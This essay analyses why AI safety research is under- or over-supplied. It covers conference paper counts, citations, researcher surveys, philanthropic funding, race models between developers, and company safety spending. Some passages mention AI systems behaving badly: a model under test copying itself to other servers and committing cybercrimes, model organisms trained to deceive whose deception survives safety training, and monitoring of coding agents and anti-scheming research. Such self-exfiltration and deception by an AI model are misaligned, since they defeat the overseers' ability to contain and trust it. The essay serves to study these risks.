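Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Among the small topics, control (limiting the damage from a model that may be working against its operators) has nine papers, and model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study them) has five.

This distribution roughly fits the arguments about credit and profit, since interpretability suits academic careers and alignment training helps to make products that customers like. But the distribution differs quite a lot from what specialists say is most useful. *Expert Survey* asked 53 specialists to judge the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical safety and security research. They favoured early warning and monitoring of risks, and the most promising areas included tests of dangerous capabilities and better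 oversight of AI agents. Monitoring and tests of dangerous capabilities together make up less than 5% of the tracker's safety papers.

The comparison is loose, because the survey and the tracker divide the field differently. Companies and government institutes also run many of the tests for dangerous capabilities and tend to publish the results in reports, so university groups may have good reason to leave that work to them. Still, the comparison suggests that rewards may distort which safety topics researchers choose, even if they don't hold back the field as a whole.

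### Why safety articles get more citations

ETO found that safety articles from 2018 to 2023 had received an average of 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. In the previous edition, ETO had put the averages at 33 and 16. The newer tables allow a comparison within countries, and nine countries appear in the tables for both safety and AI:

| Country | Safety's share of the country's AI articles | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article |
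|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.5% | 48.1 | 33.9 |
| Germany | 3.9% | 32.3 | 27.1 |
| Canada | 3.4% | 39.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 3.2% | 37.8 | 34.2 |
| France | 2.9% | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| Italy | 2.5% | 25.5 | 22.5 |
| Japan | 1.6% | 26.9 | 13.9 |
| China | 1.5% | 35.5 | 22.3 |
| India | 1.2% | 13.0 | 11.4 |

Safety articles get more citations in all nine countries, by 11% in the United Kingdom and by 94% in Japan. American authors get more citations than most on any AI topic, and they contribute to 21% of safety articles but only 14% of AI articles. Their larger share of safety articles accounts for some of the worldwide difference in citations, but it can't explain the difference within each country.

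The citation advantage of safety articles is not confined to a few famous papers. ETO reports separately on the most cited tenth of articles, so they can be excluded. Without them, American safety articles average about 18 citations and American AI articles about 10.5. The Chinese averages are about 14 and 8.5.

Safety articles may get more citations because the best-known universities write more than their share of them, and this explanation is harder to dismiss. It seems to apply in China, where Tsinghua University contributes to 9% of safety articles but only 3% of AI articles. Tsinghua's safety articles average 56.5 citations and its AI articles 52.4, an advantage of 8%, compared with 59% for China as a whole. But the advantage is 45% at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so who writes the articles can't be the whole explanation.

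A more serious problem is that the comparison group is all AI research, much of which nobody would call capabilities research. ETO estimates that about a tenth of AI research has a medical application. The company with the seventh-largest number of AI articles is the State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity utility, whose articles average 10.4 citations. A doctoral student deciding between working on a safety test and a better training method needs to know how often each kind of paper is cited, which she can't learn from ETO's averages.

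Some company figures suggest that safety articles would do worse in a comparison with capabilities research. Meta's safety articles average 70.5 citations, compared with 112.2 for its AI articles. At Nvidia, the averages are 61.2 and 102.7. Both companies do a lot of the research that other AI researchers build on, so their AI articles are a closer match for capabilities research. But the safety averages cover only 124 articles from Meta and 83 from Nvidia, and safety articles average more citations than AI articles at Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent.

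ETO's broad definition may also hide differences between kinds of safety work. If nine-tenths of safety articles averaged 30 citations and the other tenth averaged 10, the overall average would still be 28. Articles on bias or explainability could be highly cited while articles on loss of control fell far short of the 16 citations that an ordinary AI article receives. Ruling this out would require citation figures for each topic, and the tracker lists topics but not citations.

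Growth affects the averages too. Papers in a growing field have more later papers to cite them. If every paper cites ten papers from the year before, papers receive an average of ten citations in a field of constant size and twenty in a field that doubles every year, even if they are equally well regarded. But a larger share of the papers in a growing field are recent and have had less time to collect citations. It's unclear which effect is larger here.

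These figures make it unlikely that AI researchers penalise everything ETO would call safety. They could still penalise narrower kinds of safety work, and capabilities papers at the top conferences may be cited even more. We also can't tell from citations per article whether safety gets enough credit in total, as in the earlier example of 100 AI researchers.

### Who is joining the field

Most of the growth in safety papers since 2019 has come from papers with no tie to a safety organisation, training programme or funder, which suggests that safety work does not depend on a small group of committed people. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers in the tracker had such a tie. By 2026, 150 of the 954 whose full text was available had one, or 16%. The number without a tie rose from 4 to 804.

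The figure of 150 is a minimum. The tracker searches a paper's first page and acknowledgements for names from a fixed list, and its makers think they missed about a tenth of affiliations. Correcting for that would barely change the result. A more important limitation is that researchers can be committed to safety without having any of the ties the tracker looks for. It can't distinguish a professor who has worried about AI for ten years and funds her research with an ordinary university grant from one who took up red-teaming last spring because it was getting papers accepted.

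The popularity of language models probably explains a good part of the growth in safety papers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and safety's share of conference papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, about when papers prompted by ChatGPT would be expected to appear. ETO counts more than 130,000 English-language articles on large language models between 2019 and 2024, with growth of 886%. Many safety papers are also about language models, so their number would have risen even if interest in safety itself had stayed the same. One could check this explanation by measuring whether safety's share of language-model papers rose over the same period.

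ChatGPT also made some safety research easier. A student with a laptop and a small budget could now look for failures in a product that millions of people used. She could report the share of her attacks that worked, which fits the argument about measurement.

The rewards for safety research are real even if it is a fashion. A researcher who works on safety because it is popular is responding to credit, just like one who works on capabilities for the same reason. But fashions pass, and a student starting a doctorate now has to guess what reviewers and employers will want in five years.

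The rising share of accepted papers that are about safety doesn't show that reviewers treat safety papers fairly either. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers and accepts 2,500, of which 8.3%, or about 208, are about safety. If 830 of the submissions were about safety, reviewers accepted 25% of them, the same as for other topics. If 1,200 were, the acceptance rate for safety was 17%, and if 600 were, it was 35%. The three conferences accept between 20% and 30% of papers overall, according to the tracker, which has no rates by topic. Without those rates, a large number of safety submissions reviewed unusually harshly would look the same as a smaller number reviewed leniently.

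### Academic careers

There is very little evidence on careers, which may matter more to a student than citations do. Nobody seems to have a good count of university posts or doctoral theses in AI safety. Nor does any study seem to have followed students who chose safety and similar students who chose capabilities to compare whether they got jobs, where, and at what salary.

Conference papers are a poor substitute because a research group can write one paper on red-teaming between two on faster training, and the tracker counts the red-teaming paper without recording what the group does for the rest of the year. The figures above are mildly encouraging for safety researchers if hiring committees look at citations and conference papers. But a committee may also consider whether a candidate's subject counts as part of computer science, or whether she can teach the standard courses, and the figures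 don't measure how those questions affect hiring.

### What researchers say they want

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about safety since 2016. In the survey that Jones used for his estimate of the risk, it described safety research as work whose main aim is to reduce the risks of AI systems, beyond what making them more capable already achieves. It asked how much society should prioritise such research compared with now. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 70% of respondents in 2023 wanted it prioritised more, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. Researchers answered the newest round in December 2024, and it came out in September 2026. The figure had reached 72%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site.

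*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a similar result from a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which 68% of respondents said that the field should give safety a higher priority. The survey used a different, broad definition of safety that included making AI systems more robust and trustworthy.

AI Impacts asked researchers about safety research relative to its current level, which was rising. Safety's share at the three conferences rose from 1.0% in 2022 to 4.2% in 2024, but the proportion of researchers who wanted more didn't fall. Either they wanted a much larger increase or, which seems at least as likely, they answered without a definite idea of the current level.

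Portfolio reports that only about 10% of the researchers invited to the newest survey replied (2,052 of 19,874), and that 1,580 replies remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, but even if only half of those who didn't reply wanted more safety research, the overall share would be about 52%. The survey also probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who have been publishing less at the conferences from which the organisers took their list.

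About seven in ten researchers want more safety research, while about one conference paper in 24 was about safety in 2024. Free riding could explain this gap, but researchers can also favour more safety research without choosing to do it themselves. The survey question was about society's priorities, and respondents didn't have to name what should shrink to make room. A modest increase might have satisfied many of them.

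Other answers in the 2023 survey suggest a different reason for the gap. Grace and colleagues summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly advanced AI would give people exactly what they asked for and not what they wanted. A majority (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today. Someone with these views may work on capabilities because she thinks the problem is too hard for now or will be easier to study in later systems, and not because of incentives.

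Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Supporting safety research also doesn't imply opposing advances in capabilities. In the newest AI Impacts survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI progressed faster over the next five years, and another 34% if it progressed more slowly.

### Money for safety

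Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, keeps a list of philanthropic funders of AI safety with what they gave in 2025 and what it expects them to give in 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
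| Nine others | about 62 | about 338 |
| Total | about 566 | about 1,850 |

The totals count some money twice because some of these funders give through each other, though Manifund doubts this makes a large difference. The list also lacks 2025 figures for two of the smaller funders. The 2026 column is based on plans and estimates, so the expected tripling is not confirmed.

Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the 2025 total. Researchers whose projects don't appeal to it have few other large charities to ask, and if it changed its priorities, it could undo much of the growth within a year.

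These sums pay for more than research. BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders on the list, is best known for running courses, and safety charities also support policy work and conferences. The tracker's makers found Coefficient Giving, under its old name, in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers at the three conferences since 2019. The charity with the next highest count, the Long-Term Future Fund, appeared in ten. Even if the search missed many papers, most of the money must go to other activities or to research that appears elsewhere.

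No comparable total seems to exist for government funding. Governments pay for safety research through general science grants as well as specialised institutes, and any total would depend on whether it counted grants for work such as making medical software more reliable. Company spending is another large omission.

These gaps make it easy to exaggerate how little the world spends. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, so more than a thousandfold), Impatient_Longtermist (2025) puts global spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million, without saying what that includes, and concludes from Jones's estimates that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. Using the $1.85 billion that charities may give in 2026 instead reduces the factor to about 160 to 800. Counting government and company money would lower it further,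 as would leaving out the parts of Jones's estimate that aren't research. The $100 billion a year that Jones described as straightforward to justify is still about 54 times what the charities expect to give.

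## How profit and competition set a company's safety spending

Companies also pay for safety work that doesn't appear in conference papers or charitable grants, and they can have selfish reasons to do it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the main ones. Customers pay less for a product they believe is unsafe, or buy a rival's. An accident damages the company's reputation. Victims can sue, and regulators can fine the company or impose burdensome rules on the whole industry.

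Suppose a fault in a chatbot causes its users $10 million of harm a year and would cost $2 million a year to prevent. Users who know about the fault will pay up to $10 million a year more for a version without it, so the company can earn up to $8 million a year by preventing it. If the fault caused only $1 million of harm a year, the company would rightly not prevent it, because prevention would cost more than the harm. Profit alone leads a company to spend the right amount on safety when everyone knows how dangerous a product is and only its buyers can be harmed.

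Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, assume that AI companies care only about profit, though they don't believe it. The assumption lets them study a bad case, because other motives, such as staff not wanting to hurt people, rarely work against caution. They also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help make them that way.

### Where the private reasons fail

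Buyers often can't see how safe a model is. A hospital choosing between two chatbots can compare their prices quickly, but it would need thousands of test conversations to compare how often they recommend a dangerous dose. If the safer chatbot costs more and otherwise looks the same, the hospital has no reason to choose it. Buyers can change supplier after an accident, which works for common faults but is no use against a disaster that happens once. The company may not know how safe its own model is either, so it can spend too little on safety without meaning to.

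A good reputation can partly make up for what buyers can't see. But according to the economic research reviewed in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, it does this less well when there are more competitors or their products are more alike.

Liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent damage that exceeds what it could pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and could halve that chance for $200 million a year. The precaution would prevent an average of $500 million of damage a year, far more than it costs. But the company can't lose more than the $10 billion it is worth, so the precaution saves its owners an average of only $50 million a year, and they won't spend $200 million on it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites strong evidence of the problem from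 studies of environmental damage.

Insurance could restore the incentive. An insurer covering the full $100 billion would have to charge about $1 billion a year, or $500 million if the company took the precaution, so the company would take it. But the company wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, because its own expected loss without insurance is only $100 million a year. The paper therefore favours compulsory insurance against catastrophes. (Its author works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.) However, insurance can make a company less careful, since someone else pays for the accident. It improves safety only if the insurer checks the company's precautions and sets the price accordingly.

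Pressure from customers doesn't protect people who aren't customers. If a model helps a criminal break into a bank, the bank can't punish the model's maker by taking its business elsewhere. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an online essay by an economist who usually defends free markets, describes how such harms become harder to deal with as they spread. A noisy bakery can settle with its neighbours. If its smoke covers a city, there are too many victims to bargain with, but a city or national government can step in. Global pollution requires governments to cooperate, and they are less willing to do so if the damage will come long after the next election or if people disagree about whether it will come. The essay argues that the risk of extinction from AI has all of these features.

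Courts can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only if they can trace the harm to that company. Askell and colleagues give the example of people losing trust in what they read online, which would be hard to blame on any one company.

### A provider and the firms that use its model

Competition can increase safety spending when accidents hurt the companies that compete. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies that use the model in customer chatbots. A chatbot might give unqualified legal advice to someone asking about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation. The provider loses nothing directly, although Tsoy finds that making it liable leads to similar results.

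The provider moves first and decides how much safety data to collect for training the model. It then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Next, each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add, and finally the agencies decide how much to sell. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b sets how much accidents add to it. The provider's data is n and the agency's own is k. The exponent β sets how quickly more data reduces accidents. If β is 1, halving the cost of accidents takes twice as much data, and if β is 0.5, it takes four times as much. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data, which is less relevant to a travel agency than the agency's own. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth only 100 of the agency's, but every agency benefits from them.

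Each agency aims for a total level of safety data equal to

(β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the cost of one example and A is how strongly the agency's profit depends on its costs. It adds whatever the provider's data doesn't already supply, or nothing if the provider has supplied enough.

Tsoy finds that this target is higher than the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit. An agency that has fewer accidents can sell more cheaply and take customers from the others. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. With five agencies, β equal to 1, and products halfway between unrelated and identical on Tsoy's scale, the formulas give a target 53% above the level that is best for industry profit.

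Industry profit leaves out what customers gain from cheaper products, so it can't show on its own that the agencies spend too much on safety. When Tsoy includes this gain, the five agencies' target is about 3% too low, though it becomes too high if their products are more alike. This measure still omits the harm that accidents do to customers. More competitors can also reduce safety. With five agencies instead of two, each sells less and has less to gain from lower costs, so its target falls by 17%.

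The provider has a different problem, because it has to do extra safety work before it negotiates its fees. Suppose the work would cost it $30 million and save each of the five agencies $10 million, for an overall industry gain of $20 million. An agency with equal bargaining power will hand over only half of what it saves, so the provider would collect $25 million and lose $5 million. It therefore doesn't do the work. All five agencies would be better off if they agreed beforehand to pay it more, but separate fee negotiations don't produce such an agreement.

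This doesn't always make the final products less safe. With equal bargaining power, flat subscription fees and ρ at 0.5, the provider collects about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, as long as the agencies still add some of their own. The agencies then make up the difference, so their products are just as safe but the industry pays more. The provider's choice affects total safety only when it collects so much data that the agencies add none. In that case, again with β at 1, it collects 24% less data than would be best for industry profit if there are two agencies, but 11% more if there are five. This is because each agency will pay more for an advantage when it has more rivals, so the provider can charge more.

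The model is entirely theoretical, and it has only one provider, whereas several developers compete to sell the leading AI models. It also assumes that accidents cost the agencies money, so it leaves out most of the failures described above. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. The cost formula describes everyday errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, that become steadily rarer with more training data.

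### Two companies deciding whether to rush

Competition can have the opposite effect when companies compete to be first. Suppose two developers are each about to release a model and can either spend three more months testing it or rush. Their profits, in billions of dollars, are as follows, with company A's first:

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 10, 10 | 4, 13 |
| **A rushes** | 13, 4 | 6, 6 |

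If B is careful, A earns 13 by rushing and 10 by being careful. If B rushes, A earns 6 by rushing and 4 by being careful. A therefore rushes whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. They earn 6 each, although they would earn 10 each if both were careful.

Now suppose customers find out when a company has skipped its tests, and some of them switch to a careful rival. This costs a company that rushes alone 4, so it earns 9 instead of 13. Being careful is now the best reply to a careful rival, because 10 is more than 9. But it is still a mistake against a rival that rushes. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, A should be careful when

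10p + 4(1 − p) > 9p + 6(1 − p),

which means when p is more than two-thirds. Askell and colleagues use this kind of calculation to show why trust matters. Companies are also more likely to cooperate if they gain more from everyone being careful, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by rushing alone, or lose more when everyone rushes.

Customers can punish a company for rushing only if they can switch to a careful one, but liability can deter rushing even when every rival rushes. If rushing brings an average of 4 in damages whatever the rival does, a company that rushes earns 9 against a careful rival and 2 against one that also rushes. It would earn more by being careful in either case, and any expected damages above 3 would be enough to ensure this. However, a company that can't afford the full damages doesn't expect to pay them, so liability may not deter it from risking the largest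 accidents.

Companies also release models repeatedly, which makes caution easier to sustain. Suppose that, in the original table, each company stays careful until the other rushes, and then rushes every time. A company that rushes first gains 3 once and loses 4 in every later round. Staying careful is the better choice if the chance of another round is always above three-sevenths, or about 43%, and each company can see what the other did. Askell and colleagues point out that very fast progress could weaken this incentive. If one release could decide the whole market, a company has little reason to fear what its rival will do next time.

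How much a company gains by rushing is uncertain. Askell and colleagues assume that coming first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they acknowledge that companies often do better by entering later, when they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also ask why drug companies, which have plenty to gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies bear much of the cost of unsafe products. If so, AI companies' willingness to rush depends on rules and markets that can change.

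*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* applies similar reasoning to employees. An engineer who thinks her work is dangerous can justify staying, because if she quits, the company will hire someone almost as good. One reader questioned whether this excuses a chief executive, who has much more control over the company's spending.

### Racing to build the most powerful AI

Companies can also cut safety a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models N teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, x, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, x − s, wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

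A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all teams have the same level of safety and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, d. Its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it, so it gains d × s × e / μ. But it would have won anyway in one case out of N, and in those cases it has added d to the chance of disaster, which costs it d/N. The gain and the loss are equal when

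s = μ / (e × N).

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one-half and has a one-in-four chance of winning safely. If both had chosen complete safety, each would have had a one-in-two chance.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. In the first case, a team chooses s = x / (e × (N − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. In the second, the strongest team wins, and its safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, there is a 70% chance of disaster. With e at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

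| What the teams know | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 | Two teams, μ = 10 | Five teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

The danger is much lower when μ is 10, because skill then matters far more than skipping precautions. More teams generally make the race more dangerous, except when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Less enmity always helps where there is any danger. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities and a μ of 2, halving enmity lowers the risk from 60% to 20%.

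Teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. At this level of enmity, knowing every team's capability is at least as dangerous as knowing only one's own. A leader that discovers a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When enmity is low, knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or e for real AI companies. The model also assumes that the race has a finish line, that precautions always slow a team down, that the team with the highest score is certain to win, and that only the winner can cause a disaster.

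Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax the last two assumptions. They write about two states racing for a dangerous military technology, so applying their results to companies takes some caution. In their model, luck can let the weaker side win. The chance that the side with the higher score wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

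where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 99% chance when m is 10. Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because a small cut in safety then buys a large increase in the chance of winning.

Luck also changes how information affects safety. Two rivals who learn each other's capabilities may cut safety if they find they are close, or feel less pressure to cut it if they find they are far apart. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. Armstrong and colleagues modelled the extreme case, in which the smallest lead guarantees victory. A market in which the second-best model still has many buyers is probably some way from that extreme, so AI companies that reveal their progress may create less danger than the earlier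 model suggests.

Emery-Xu and colleagues then consider the case where the loser's precautions matter too, which seems closer to an industry where several companies release powerful models. Safety becomes partly a public good, and each side relies on the other's efforts. Suppose neither side knows its own or the other's capabilities, enmity is at its maximum, and both sides' precautions count equally. If each side would have chosen less than complete safety when only the winner's precautions mattered, it now chooses half as much safety. A side that would have chosen complete safety may also cut back, but by at most half.

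The historical cases used to illustrate the model are weaker evidence than the mathematics might suggest. In the late 1950s, for example, the United States wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. This shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can speed up a race, but missile counts don't measure how much safety either side gave up.

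### Which kinds of safety a market supplies

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sorts accidents by whether they hurt customers or outsiders, and by whether they are small and frequent or large and rare. Its examples from AI show how the private incentives differ:

| | Hurts customers | Hurts outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A user follows a model's bad advice. Customers notice and may leave. | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work. Customers may not mind, but the owner can sue. |
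| **Large and rare** | A coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down systems across many businesses. Customers care, but may not see the danger beforehand, and the damage may exceed what the company can pay. | A model under test copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes. Customers have little influence, and the damage may exceed what the company can pay. |

Markets should do best at preventing small accidents that hurt customers, and most of the errors in Tsoy's model are of this kind. Companies have the least incentive to prevent large, rare accidents that hurt outsiders. A company that pays to prevent them keeps little of the benefit, even counting the losses it avoids itself, and it may fall behind a rival that doesn't.

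Safety research is harder to place in the table because one discovery can prevent several kinds of accident. Competition can make this research unprofitable even when it protects customers. A dominant company may gain enough from a project to cover its cost, but when several companies divide the customers, each may gain too little to pay for it alone.

Companies in other industries have sometimes solved this problem by sharing the cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* mentions that car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. The insurers pay for accidents whichever brand of car is involved, so they gain from research that a single carmaker might not fund. AI developers have a similar shared interest because a disaster at one company could ruin the reputation of all of them, but each would still prefer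 that the others pay to prevent it.

A company could therefore spend heavily on safety and still neglect the most dangerous risks. If it doubled its safety budget to reduce bad advice and software bugs, its customers would be safer, but the public could be just as exposed to a rare disaster as before.

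## What AI companies have put into safety

If companies pay mainly for the safety work that benefits them, their safety research should lean towards problems whose solutions also improve products. The best starting point for checking this is *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, the 2024 study by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams. They looked for papers on making large-scale accidents and misuse less likely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and put each one under the topic that fitted it best:

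| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: training models on people's judgements | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability: working out what goes on inside a model | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness: coping with unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations: testing for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking: measuring and reducing a model's tendency to gain power | 3 | 4% |
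| Honesty: getting models to report what they believe | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design: new kinds of AI that are safer from the start | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms: building misbehaving models in order to study them | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety: risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Control: limiting the damage a misaligned model can do | 0 | 0% |

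These figures show how the companies divided their published safety research, but not how much of their research was about safety, because the study counted only safety research.

### Safety research that improves the product

Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives for each topic. Safety research may improve a company's reputation with customers and potential recruits, help it comply with regulations, or make its products more useful.

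Training language models on human feedback benefits companies in three ways. The largest benefit is that the model does what users ask. Without this training, it simply continues whatever they typed, which makes it awkward to use. A trained chatbot also insults fewer users, which protects the company's reputation, and gives less advice on committing crimes, which may keep regulators away.

Researchers first developed the technique for safety, so it is a serious counterexample to the idea that companies can't profit from safety research. It is less impressive as protection against disasters. Ren and colleagues found in their work on safetywashing that people prefer answers from smarter models. A rater also can't reliably judge an answer she doesn't understand.

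The 39% also includes research on that last problem. In one proposed method, debate, two copies of an AI argue and a person decides who is right. This might help people supervise systems that know more than they do, but it does little for today's products. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the human-feedback methods that already worked, because those offered quicker and more certain rewards.

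Interpretability fits the incentives less well. Most customers will never notice it, and its commercial benefits are indirect, yet it accounts for almost a quarter of the papers. It may help companies hire, since good engineers can recognise impressive work. But Anthropic wrote most of these papers, and the study suggests they could also reflect that company's values and history.

Research on other topics could harm the company that does it. For example, a company might train a small model to deceive people, as a model organism, and find that standard safety training doesn't remove the deception. The result could alarm the public and encourage new regulation. If one of the company's products later deceives someone, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent because it knew of the danger. In multi-agent safety, it may be hard to say who is to blame when several companies' systems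 cause an accident together, so each company has less reason to prevent one.

Companies may fund safety evaluations for the wrong reasons. A company wants tests it can show to regulators, but it also wants to pass them. Paying outsiders to design the tests only partly solves this, because a tester who hopes for more work may make them easy. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought governments and charities should support research on safety evaluations however much companies spend on it.

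These explanations are plausible, but they come from the same report as the counts. Explaining why companies neglect a topic is easier once the count is known, so the study's predictions are a better test of them.

### How the predictions have done

Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would remain reluctant to study model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They expected somewhat more research on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning, and no large decline in work on the four biggest topics.

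Nobody seems to have repeated the count, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked companies about their safety teams and collected information on the outside research the companies support.

| Topic | Prediction in 2024 | Signs by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Some growth | OpenAI lists a group or project on oversight and control |
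| Honesty | Some growth | OpenAI lists work on faithfulness and "anti-scheming" |
| Model organisms | Continued neglect | Staff at all three companies mentor outside researchers on it |
| Multi-agent safety | Continued neglect | Missing from OpenAI's list and from the topics of Anthropic's fellowship |
| Safety by design | Continued neglect | Missing from both, but Google DeepMind's research fund covers "robust safety guarantees" |

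The predictions about control and honesty look right. OpenAI now uses one AI model to monitor its internal coding agents for behaviour that users didn't intend, which is close to what control researchers had proposed. The prediction about model organisms looks doubtful, though mentoring a few outsiders takes far fewer resources than running a large programme. Multi-agent safety seems to have stayed neglected. But Google DeepMind was already studying how AI agents interact in 2024, in papers that the study's search missed, and it may have continued without calling the work safety research.

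### Counting papers

The institute also counts safety papers by company, extending a collection that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had kept until July 2025. Its totals for the three leading companies are:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 22 | 34 | 38 | 20 |

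It found nine papers from Meta and four from Alibaba Cloud over the whole period, and none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Profit alone doesn't easily explain such large differences between companies that face broadly similar markets.

The three companies' total rose by 73% between 2023 and 2025, while the number of safety papers at the three big machine-learning conferences rose more than sevenfold. Company safety research may have grown more slowly than academic safety research, or companies may have published a smaller share of their work.

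*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimated the share of published research that is about safety by using a language model to sort the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 entries in Google DeepMind's publication index. The share had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind and fallen clearly at Anthropic, the company best known for caring about safety.

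The fall at Anthropic may reflect changes in its publishing more than changes in its research. Anthropic puts many alignment results on a separate site, and it may have started to write more about its coding products. Suppose a company runs 90 capabilities projects and 10 safety projects, and publishes 9 capabilities projects and 8 safety projects. Safety then makes up 47% of its publications and 10% of its projects. If it publishes 20 capabilities projects instead of 9, safety's share of its publications falls to 29%, even though its mix of projects has not changed.

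Companies rarely publish their best methods for making models more capable, so this problem is probably large. The counts also give a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project.

### Counting people

A headcount avoids some of these problems because it includes people whose work stays secret. After the companies declined to give figures, the columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London firm that collects business data, to estimate how many of their staff worked on safety (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%.

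The estimate could be too high or too low. Glass.ai counted fellows on temporary contracts and people who had taken part in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. But it must have missed staff whose online profiles don't describe their work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low, and again declined to supply their own. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number whose daily job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, and that safety was part of all its key teams.

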